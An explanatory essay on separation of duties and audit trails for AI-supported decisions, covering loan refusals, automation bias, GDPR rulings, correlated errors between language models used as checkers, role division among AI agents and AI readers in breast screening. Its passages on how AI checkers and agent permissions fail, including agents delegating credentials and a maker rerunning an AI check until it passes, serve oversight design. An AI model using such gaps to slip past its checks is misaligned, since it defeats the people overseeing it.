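# Separation of duties and audit trails when organisations use AI to support decisions

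## How organisations check decisions, and where AI comes in

Separation of duties and audit trails are two controls that organisations use to catch error and fraud in their decisions. Separation of duties divides a task so that no single party can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. An audit trail is a protected, chronological record that lets an outsider reconstruct who did what, and on what basis. Banks and government offices used both controls long before they had computers, and designed them around people, who can look at a case, disagree with a colleague and give reasons afterwards.

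In a conventional company, the checks follow the line of command. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes how the board sets strategy, management turns the strategy into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules and use discretion in cases the rules don't cover. Three "lines of defence" guard against failure. The business unit manages its own risks, a separate compliance function advises on the rules and checks that staff follow them, and internal audit reports directly to the board. Much of this stops working when a machine-learning system, which derives its own rules from past data, takes over front-line decisions. Managers have to state their objectives more precisely than they ever needed to for human staff. Auditors who used to ask a clerk for reasons may find rules that nobody can read and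 no record of why the system decided as it did.

In a common arrangement, usually called decision support, a system scores, ranks, summarises or recommends, and a person formally makes the decision.

### A refused loan

In an invented example, someone applies to a lender for a car loan. The lender's AI system estimates a 35 per cent chance of default, above the lender's ceiling of 25 per cent, and recommends refusal. It also writes a paragraph of reasons: two missed payments last year according to the credit file, debts that take up a large share of income, and only eight months in the current job. A loan officer reads the application and the paragraph, can ask the system questions, and decides to refuse. A colleague has to release the decision before any letter goes out. Some months later, an internal auditor picks the file as part of a sample and tries to work out whether the refusal was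 sound.

Now suppose the credit bureau has confused the applicant with someone who has a similar name, and the missed payments are that other person's. The applicant has sent a letter about the mistake, with bank statements, and these are in the file. Without the missed payments, the estimate would drop to about 20 per cent and the application would pass. The officer or the releasing colleague could catch the error. The auditor could too, but by then the applicant has probably bought the car some other way or gone without.

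An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, as when an officer reads the letter and approves a loan the system recommended refusing. An officer who has the letter but refuses the loan because the system recommended it shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, despite other available evidence. Missing a problem can do as much harm as following bad advice. If the system had recommended approval and missed a forged payslip, an officer who checked only what the system flagged would have missed the forgery too and seen no reason to disagree.

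Agreeing with the system does not prove that an officer is biased. The system may be right about most applicants, and an officer who checks the file and then agrees has done the job. But the signature on a refusal does not show how carefully the officer checked the file.

Staff who have the power to override an AI system may not use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives two reasons. Staff fear the consequences of overruling a recommendation that later proves correct, and they feel unqualified to dispute a system that works on complex or specialised data. When they do use their own judgement, it may not favour the applicant. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in lending and human resources,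 which compared an AI system designed to reduce bias with one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The lender in this case bought its AI system from a software company. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops the system, and the lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A bank that trains its own model is both. The distinction matters because providers and deployers know and control different things. Here, the provider knows how the model weighs its inputs, while the deployer holds the applicant's letter, sets the 25 per cent ceiling and decides how many files an officer must clear in a day.

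Checks by people removed from individual cases are also useful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can halt or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results in bulk and can have the system retrained or redesigned. The loan officer can correct one mixed-up credit file, but it takes someone who can look across thousands of files to notice that such mix-ups fall mostly on applicants with a few common surnames.

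### Decision support and automated decisions

If the lender removed the officer and the colleague and sent a refusal whenever the estimate passed 25 per cent, it would be using automated decision-making rather than decision support. The ride-hailing company Uber used a process of this kind, suspending drivers automatically for low customer ratings or suspected fraud and permanently deactivating the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that the suspected fraud included unnecessary detours to raise the fare. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over events between 2020 and 2022. Uber has appealed and says that people now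 take part in these decisions.

The fine rests on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. Under *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court (the CJEU), a loan officer's signature does not by itself take a lender outside that rule, at least for credit scores. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it, since otherwise the agency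 would escape the rule by calling its work preparatory. On that reasoning, if an outside provider computes the 35 per cent estimate and officers nearly always follow it, the decision in the loan case may already have been made before the officer opens the file.

Draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), counts a decision as solely automated unless a person is meaningfully involved in it. That person must have the authority and discretion to change the outcome, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and review the relevant data before the decision takes effect. A human resources manager who reviews clocking-in data and then issues a warning for lateness is meaningfully involved. If a bank sets credit limits from a customer profile and brings in a person only when the customer complains, those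 decisions are solely automated. The ICO applies the test to each decision separately, so spot checks do not satisfy it. In the loan case, the auditor's sampling therefore cannot turn an automated refusal into a human one. The officer or the releasing colleague must be meaningfully involved before the refusal takes effect.

In some cases between the clear ones, a person decides but is influenced by the system's recommendation. The EDPS discusses this as "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the tool. This suggests that the tool was in effect deciding, but does not prove it, because careful officers with an accurate tool would also agree with it most of the time. A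 better test is whether people overrule the tool when it is wrong and the evidence against it is within reach, like the letter in the loan file. The EDPS advises deployers to presume, as a precaution, that the system is deciding wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to build their oversight accordingly.

### From a number to a written case

Older methods of explanation show which inputs moved a score. The simplest version comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, which lenders have long used. If *p* is the probability of default, each *x* a fact about the applicant and each *β* the weight that the model attaches to that fact, then

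$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

and each product *βx* is one fact's contribution. Say that the model in the loan case starts from −1.8, which corresponds to a default probability of 14 per cent. The missed payments add 0.8, the existing debts 0.5 and the short time in the job 0.2, while savings take off 0.3. The total is −0.6, or 35 per cent. Strike out the missed payments and it falls to −1.4, or 20 per cent. More complex models have no such weights to read off, so analysts use methods such as SHAP, which borrows from game theory to split a model's output into contributions that likewise add up. Either way the officer gets a list of inputs with signed numbers beside them.

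Explanatory AI gives reasons and sources for its recommendation in ordinary language and can answer questions about it. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) define it by its purpose of helping people understand a recommendation well enough to act on it. They write that older methods explain how a model arrived at its output, while explanatory AI explains why the output makes sense. They expect the two to be used together. For example, a loan officer might keep the list of contributions for the regulator and use the narrative to explain the decision to the applicant. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model that produces the explanation as part of making the decision, with mortgage approval as the test setting.

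A reviewer has more to check in a persuasive paragraph than in a number. The list of contributions contains only claims about how much each input moved the score. The paragraph in the loan case includes the claims that the applicant missed two payments, that those payments drove the estimate, and that they are good grounds for expecting default. It also implies that nothing else in the file matters much. Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

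It is especially hard to tell from an explanation's prose whether the stated reasons drove the estimate. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on consumer loans with three older commercial language models. The language models made one error in 3,000 attempts when copying out a credit model's ranked factors. When asked to name the top four factors without a ranking or examples, they matched less than a quarter on average. In that case they had the applicant's details and the predicted probability, but not how the credit model weighed those details, so a more capable language model with the same information would still have to guess. Meske and colleagues accordingly allow an explanation to leave out a secondary factor but never to assert a reason that the underlying output does not support.

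AI explanations can also sway the people checking a decision. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake online reviews, people rated written explanations well above highlighted words for trust and persuasiveness. Such ratings are weak evidence of the quality of the resulting decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that written explanations led people to follow an AI's predictions more often, including wrong ones, with no gain in accuracy.

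Still, the paragraph gives the officer a specific claim to check, though how much this helps depends on whether anyone goes back to the file. The applicant's letter contradicts "two missed payments last year", and an officer who checks that claim against the file will see the conflict sooner than one who starts from a contribution of +0.8.

### Authority, accountability and trust

Any arrangement of this kind raises three questions: who really decides, who answers for the result, and who has reason to rely on it.

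Authority is the right to decide, and a person can have it without effective control over the outcome. The loan officer has authority, but if the lender allows four minutes a file and discourages overrides, control has passed to the system and to whoever set the 25 per cent ceiling. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

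Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. No one fulfilled this duty to the SCHUFA applicant. When she asked about her data, the agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret and said its clients made the decisions. The CJEU observed that the clients generally do not have the withheld information. In the loan case, the provider, the officer and the releasing colleague could refer the question to one another in much the same way.

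Trust means expecting advice, or the institution behind it, to be sound, whereas reliance means acting on the advice. An officer with a long queue may rely on the system without trusting it. The releasing colleague relies on the officer, and has good reason to only if the officer formed their own view of the case rather than just passing on the system's. The auditor, who was not there, has to judge from the record whether anyone read the applicant's letter.

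## Separation of duties: what it is and when it works

In one form of separation of duties, one person prepares a decision and a different person must confirm it before it takes effect. Banks call these two people the maker and the checker. In the loan case, the maker is the officer who prepares the refusal, and the checker is the colleague who releases it.

### From the post room to the computer

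Accountants divide the work of handling money into four functions: authorising a transaction, having custody of the money or goods, recording the transaction, and reconciling the record with what happened. Ideally nobody performs more than one. A clerk who receives customers' cheques and can also write off bad debts could pocket a cheque and write off that customer's debt. The books would still balance and nobody would chase the customer, so the theft would stay hidden. If someone else has to approve write-offs, the clerk must convince that person that a paying customer will never pay.

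Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described the same idea for computers and called it separation of privilege. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. Since they included programs among the possible key-holders, the idea that software might be one of the parties is half a century old.

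In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the accountants' version of separation of duties to computer security. They argued that military systems were built to keep secrets, whereas a company worries more about someone corrupting its records through fraud or error. They proposed that staff should change important data only through approved programs, and that different people should carry out the different steps of a transaction. For a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. Anyone who controlled all four steps could place an order with a fictitious company and pay it. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes how a workshop that October discussed their paper and began work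 on a formal model of integrity.

The roles need not be permanent. An officer may prepare one loan and release another, as long as nobody does both for the same loan. Security specialists call this dynamic separation of duty. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, pointed out that a real commercial policy of this kind was efficient in practice but could not be implemented using only the US government's security criteria of the time.

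NIST, the US standards agency, lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 Security and Privacy Controls*. The control requires an organisation to identify and document which duties need separating, and to set up its computer accounts to enforce the division. NIST also says that the people who administer access should not administer the audit functions, since they could then give themselves a permission and remove the evidence. It warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an officer who cannot release a loan in the lending system may still be able to change the applicant's bank details in the payments system.

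### Controls that resemble it

Least privilege is the rule that each user and program should have only the access it needs for its job. It limits the damage any one party can do, but it doesn't require a second party. If a loan officer's job is to both prepare and release car loans, and the lender gives the officer access to nothing else, the lender has followed least privilege but hasn't separated duties.

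Redundancy duplicates a component so that the whole keeps working when one copy fails. It protects only against accidents that strike one copy at a time. Under a NIST control for software that filters data passing between secure networks, two filters count as independent only if they run as separate processes and use different code and supporting libraries, for example image filters built on two vendors' libraries. Two installations of the same filter would let the same malicious image through.

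"A human in the loop" means only that a person takes part somewhere in an automated process. A loan officer who reads the AI's recommendation and sends the letter on their own is a human in the loop, but no second party can stop the letter. Conversely, two programs with different permissions can divide a task between them without involving a person.

### Why a second party should help

The argument for adding a checker rests on four premises:

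- The parties err differently, so one notices what the other overlooks.
- Their interests differ, so the checker gains nothing by letting a bad decision through.
- Collusion is costly, because the maker has to find a willing partner and risks exposure by asking.
- The checker has the information, the time and the standing to object.

Catching honest mistakes depends mostly on the first premise, and catching fraud depends mostly on the two about interests and collusion. Both also require the last premise. An arrangement can therefore protect well against fraud but poorly against error. This happens easily when an AI system supplies the first answer.

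### The chance that both parties miss an error

The first premise can be put in numbers. Let *a* be the share of errors that one party misses and *b* the share that the other misses. If the two are independent, so that a miss by one tells us nothing about whether the other will miss the same error, they both miss a share *ab*. Otherwise a term for the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, comes in:

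$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

This is the ordinary definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events, rearranged. The square root is the product of their standard deviations.

If a maker misses 5 per cent of errors and a checker independently misses 10 per cent, both miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rate rises by 0.5 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 3.3 percentage points, to about 3.8 per cent. Out of 1,000 errors, about 38 then get past both of them instead of 5.

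Both parties are as careful as before, but of the 50 errors that get past the maker, the independent checker catches 45 and the correlated checker only 12. The correlated checker does about as well as an independent checker who misses three errors in every four. At a correlation of about 0.69, the highest possible with these miss rates, the checker catches none of the 50.

A lender that tests its officers and its AI system separately can measure *a* and *b* but not *ρ*. To measure *ρ*, it has to give both the same files, containing known errors, and count the errors that both miss.

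### Different models, similar mistakes

An AI system bought from a different company to check another may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred language models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among those options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

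Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and another from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A lender that bought one to make decisions and the other to check them would not have had an independent check.

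These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't values of *ρ*. They matter when a checker works out its own answer and compares the two. Such a checker can spot a problem even when its own answer is wrong, as long as the two wrong answers differ. They can't differ in a loan decision where the only answers are approve and refuse. Comparing the two parties' reasons might still expose the error, if one refuses because of missed payments and the other because of income.

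Kim and colleagues also used one model to mark the others' answers. The marking models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They measured how far each pair shared wrong answers beyond chance, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum). They also estimated how differently each pair wrote by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together and measuring how much the texts had in common. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors and the most different scored 0.086, which is about half as much but still above chance. Whether a pair's answers differed in meaning made almost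 no difference. The study compared pairs without testing them as teams, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models by how differently they write produces a better team.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote discarded correct answers when they were in the minority. An organisation could instead send any case on which the models disagree to a person, though this would mean more cases to review.

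*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in probability forecasts on 568 questions. Earlier research, which used different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a maker and a checker. Song planted 150 errors in 30 items generated by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. A new session of the same model found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. The two reviewers both found 35 errors and both missed 65. Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both have missed about 54. The observed counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between the two reviewers' misses.

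That is low enough for the second model to be worth having. The mixed pair found 56.7 per cent of the errors, against 42.7 per cent for two reviews by the original model. But GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from using two different models. The mixed pair's result was also the best of several runs, which ranged from 45 to 57 per cent. A cheap model from a third company was no better than the original model checking its own work.

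Using a different model as the reviewer also has a drawback. In Song's experiment, about 9 per cent of the outside models' false alarms appeared to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often when it flagged a tool mentioned in the text as non-existent. If the reviewer raises many such alarms, staff learn to ignore them.

A person and an AI system probably differ more than two language models do. The credit model in the loan case has no input for a letter, so it misses the mix-up every time, while an officer who opens the file may well catch it. Breast-screening programmes have run large trials to measure how much this difference helps in practice.

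### Interests, collusion and the power to object

An AI system earns no commission and has no relatives who need loans, so it seems to have a clear advantage over a human colleague on the premise about interests. But people still choose what the system optimises and where to set the ceiling. If the sales department sets the ceiling for the AI checker, sales has an interest on both sides of the decision, and the software makes this harder to see.

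*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) treats the design of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than only advise, as a power that needs its own check. It recommends an independent audit, for example by a board risk committee, internal audit or an outside firm, so that the technology managers who build and deploy the agents do not hold that power alone. On this argument, a company that documents every human approval has not reduced its exposure if it leaves its agents' settings to vendor defaults and individual engineers.

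The usual division of duties also leaves out the applicant's interests. The loan officer and the colleague who checks the decision both work for the lender, and the lending and hiring professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Two such people protect the lender well against a bad loan, but neither represents an applicant who deserved a loan.

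Collusion between people is risky because the maker has to ask a colleague, who may refuse or report the request. When the checker is an AI system, an officer who can edit the income field and rerun the estimate until the application passes can get round the check without an accomplice. In that case, separation of duties works only if the lender prevents the maker from changing the data and settings that the checker depends on. NIST's rule about administrators protects audit functions in the same way.

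AI agents complicate separation of duties further because they can hand work to other agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes agents that start subordinate agents and pass them instructions and credentials, often without anyone verifying the relationship or saying who is accountable for it. An agent that prepares a payment and an agent that approves it may be listed as separate accounts even though one started the other and gave it access. Whoever checks the separation has to trace where each agent's access rights came from.

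A checker also needs the power to object, which depends on time, information and standing. People who check AI output are often short of time. If a system drafts 1,000 loan decisions a day and each takes four minutes to check, the checking takes 67 hours a day. The lender can hire eight or nine people to do it, spend less time on each decision or check fewer of them. An AI checker has enough time but may lack information, because it sees only the documents it has been connected to. The applicant's letter, for example, might be a scan in another folder. The AI checker's standing depends on the software around it. It has none if the maker can close its warning with a click, but it has more than most junior staff if the payment cannot go out until the warning is resolved.

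### Two people who see the AI's answer first

Suppose the lender keeps two people on every file, and both see the AI's recommendation before they read anything else. Are they two checks?

In an invented example, an organisation has 1,000 files, each with one mistake in it. Working without the AI, each person misses 10 per cent of the mistakes, independently of the others. The AI catches 900 of the mistakes and misses 100. A person who has seen the AI's answer overlooks only 2 per cent of the mistakes it points out, but goes along with it 60 per cent of the time when it has missed a mistake and recommended the wrong outcome. Any one objection stops the decision.

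| Arrangement | Mistakes each person misses | Mistakes both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the AI's answer first | 100 and 100 | 10 |
| Both see it first | 78 and 78 | 36 |
| One sees it first | 78 and 100 | 8 |

Each person misses 78 mistakes with the AI, compared with 100 without it, but the pair does much worse with the AI. Nearly all of the 36 mistakes that get past both people are among the 100 that the AI missed. Each person goes along with the AI in 60 per cent of those cases, so both do in 36 per cent. Although the two never speak to each other, reading the same recommendations is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.42 between their misses.

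The result depends on the assumption that people follow a wrong recommendation 60 per cent of the time. If they did so only 20 per cent of the time, both would miss about 4 of the 1,000 mistakes, and showing the AI's answer to everyone would be the better policy. Real colleagues also tend to make errors on the same difficult files, with or without AI, so the 10 in the first row is optimistic. Still, an organisation that tests only how individuals perform with the system would see each of them improve and might never test how the pair performs together.

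Independent judgement helps, meaning a judgement that a party forms before seeing the other's answer. In the last row, one person who judges this way is enough to bring the figure down to 8. That person needs the whole file, including the letter, but not the recommendation or the officer's view. In the loan case, the releasing colleague instead gets the AI's paragraph and the officer's signature, and perhaps has no time to open the file. Song mentions a pilot in which AI reviewers worked in a chain of worker, verifier and director. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. The pilot was small and the reviewers were language models, but many approval screens put people in the same position.

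The separation of duties still protects against fraud, because the officer cannot release a loan to a friend without the colleague's approval, regardless of what they both read beforehand.

### Two copies of one model

An organisation could replace both people with copies of the same language model. One copy would read the application and draft the decision, and the other would review the draft and release it. Each would run as a separate process with its own instructions.

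Two copies of the same model can arguably count as two parties. The lender can let the first copy only draft and the second only release, so neither can do both. A language model's output also varies between runs, so the second copy will catch some errors that the first made by chance. In Song's experiment, three single runs of the same model over the same material found 56, 37 and 29 of the errors.

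But a second run does not catch errors that the model misses every time. Suppose each copy misses 5 per cent of errors, and four-fifths of those misses come from a fixed blind spot, such as always favouring the credit file over a letter from the applicant. Both copies then miss about 4 per cent of errors, and the correlation between their misses is close to 0.8. Adding a third copy, or even a tenth, would still leave about 4 per cent undetected.

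Different instructions may help less than hoped. Song compared the findings of pairs of sessions and found that sessions of the same model under the same conditions shared 52 to 62 per cent of them. Moving the same model from the original conversation to a fresh one left the overlap at 60 per cent. The overlap fell only with a model from another company, to between 37 and 46 per cent. These figures are only suggestive, because overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds.

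Two copies are not independent under NIST's definition for filters, because they run the same code, even if as separate processes. They also share a provider, whose next update may change both, and the same team at the lender probably writes the instructions for both. Although they count as two parties for permissions, their judgement is close to that of one reviewer reading the file twice. That has some value, but the lender should not count it as a second opinion.

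### Dividing roles among AI agents

Official guidance on dividing work between agents is recent and still general. Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, presents it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four themes: limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to take responsibility. In the United States, NIST has proposed versions of its SP 800-53 controls for single agents and for groups of agents working together.

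*CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating companies' agents, includes segregation of duties and approval thresholds among its checks for an agent that handles expenses and approvals. Several designs remove the model's power to act. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), the model can only propose an action, and separate software then allows it, refuses it, or halts the run and saves its state until a person decides. After a refusal, the agent may not try again through another tool or agent. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) splits the work among a worker that proposes, a critic that can veto, a gateway that executes and a verifier that inspects the result. They can affect things outside the system only through the gateway.

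*L3M* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can grant permissions to agents that it starts, but never to itself. Each approval names the exact version the checker approved, so nobody can alter the text between approval and execution. This rule would work just as well for paper files. In the loan case, the colleague would release one particular letter, and any change to it would need a new release.

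The documents that an AI system consults need to be checked separately from its recommendations. If someone rewrites the lender's credit policy so that a single missed payment is grounds for refusal, the change affects every later application, and officers who check recommendations against the policy will find that they comply. *ContextNest* (2026) applies the maker–checker rule to such documents. In its governed mode, authors cannot approve their own versions for use by AI, however senior they are. Because the underlying system enforces the rule, a modified client program cannot bypass it. The software also has an ungoverned mode, in which one person can write and publish a document alone.

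Software can enforce a rule about permissions without exception, which banks could never guarantee with clerks, but it has no comparable way to ensure that two parties make different mistakes. The worker and the critic in *Beyond Autonomy* run as separate processes with separate instructions, but if the same model runs both, they are like the two copies in the thought experiment. To measure how much its critic helps, a lender could plant errors in a few hundred old files, as Song did with tutorials and code, and count how many get past both the worker and the critic.

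## AI as one of two readers in breast screening

Breast screening is the best-tested case of dividing one judgement between people and AI. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), and researchers have tried several ways of giving part of that work to AI, in studies covering more than 600,000 women. Researchers can also check these readings better than a lender can check its decisions, because biopsies show which of the recalled women had cancer and cancer registries show which of the others were diagnosed later.

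### Two radiologists and a consensus meeting

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the procedure in Norway. Two radiologists read each scan independently and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If both give only 1s, the woman gets the all-clear. If either gives a 2 or higher, radiologists discuss the scan at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Some programmes use arbitration instead, where another radiologist or a small group settles the disagreement. For every 1,000 women screened in Norway in 2024, 72 scans went to consensus, and radiologists recalled 32 women and found about six cancers. Half of all readings took 25 seconds or less.

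At the first stage, one suspicious reader is enough to send a scan to the meeting, so a cancer is missed only if both readers miss it. Readers at the meeting then rule out false alarms. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a study of the Norwegian programme, found that for 23 per cent of the detected cancers, one of the two radiologists had scored the scan as negative. A single reader chosen at random would have missed about half of those. Readers at the meeting also make mistakes, and women whose scans they dismissed were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared.

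The two readers do not always judge independently. In the Skåne region of Sweden and at some British and Hungarian sites, the second reader can see what the first one decided. Some of the AI studies use programmes of this kind as their benchmark.

### AI as a reader the radiologists cannot see

The simplest change is to replace one of the two radiologists with AI. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated this with 275,900 past cases from Britain and Hungary, pairing the first radiologist's recorded opinion with the AI's. The pair did about as well as two radiologists had, and would have cut human work by 30 to 45 per cent, though more cases would have gone to arbitration. In the British cases, the share of cancers caught fell from 86.1 to 83.9 per cent, which was within the margin the researchers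 allowed. However, when only the AI flagged a scan, the simulation used the radiologists' original decision, so its results could not include any cancers that the AI caught but both radiologists had missed.

Someone has to act on the AI's warnings to find such cancers. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stockholm hospital did so in the ScreenTrustCAD study of 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every scan without seeing the others' results, and any of the three could send a scan to a consensus meeting. The radiologists at the meeting saw the AI's score and markings, and only they could recall a woman.

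Every scan had all three readings, so the researchers could count what each combination of readers would have found. They compared the combinations within one group of women, without random assignment.

| First readers | Scans sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
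| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI and the radiologists made different mistakes. The AI caught 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the radiologists caught 23 that the AI missed. These counts are not enough to calculate the correlation between their misses, because nobody biopsied the women whom all three readers cleared, so any cancers that all three missed were not counted.

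Subtracting the first row of the table from the last leaves 1,898 women whose scans only the AI had flagged. The meeting recalled 87 of them, fewer than 5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when a radiologist had flagged the scan. Of the 87, 19 had cancer, or 22 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the other women recalled. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing "nudged" the meeting towards dismissal. The higher cancer rate among the 87 fits that suspicion, though the numbers are small. The three first readings were independent, but the meeting knew which reader had flagged each scan. It might have been more even-handed if it had seen the suspicious spot without knowing who had flagged it.

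A German screening unit used the same third-reader design with different software and recalled more women for each extra cancer than Stockholm did. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that, among 15,356 women, the unit found 10 cancers with the AI in addition to the 105 that two radiologists found. It recalled 149 more women to find them, or about 15 for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than five in Stockholm.

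In the German unit, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found belonged to a subtype with a relatively good prognosis, whereas four of the 13 that it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that replacing one radiologist with the AI, rather than adding it as a third reader, would have missed four or five cancers. They argue for keeping both radiologists.

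AI saves no reading time if both radiologists are kept, and little working time if it replaces one of them. Hovda and colleagues estimate that radiologists at Norway's breast centres spend 9 per cent of their working time reading scans, so replacing one of the two readers would free 4.5 per cent, or 3.3 person-years across the country. If the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, the extra examinations would take 4.6 person-years, more than the time saved.

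### AI that decides how many people look

In the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden, an AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the score in their worklist before they opened a scan. The system also marked suspicious spots on higher-scoring scans. Radiologists were to switch on these marks only after reading the scan themselves. Only the radiologists decided on recall, but they were instructed to recall the riskiest 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

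No radiologist in this arrangement judges independently of the AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, write that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists who knew a scan was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms, and those who knew it was high-risk to miss fewer cancers.

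Under this design, if the AI gives a cancer a low score, the woman loses both the AI's warning and the second radiologist, and the remaining radiologist has a reason to expect no cancer.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI. The radiologists knew which group's scans they were reading and chose the group by rolling a die before each session. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44.3 per cent less reading. The difference in cancers fell just short of statistical significance, so Lång and colleagues concluded only that the procedure was safe enough to continue. Of the 244 cancers in the AI group, 208 were in scans that went to two radiologists, a rate of about one cancer for every 14 of those scans. The radiologists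 found six cancers among the 30,464 scans that scored 7 or below.

The analysis of all the women showed a larger gain. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Using AI reduced the amount of reading by 44.2 per cent. The number of false alarms was almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

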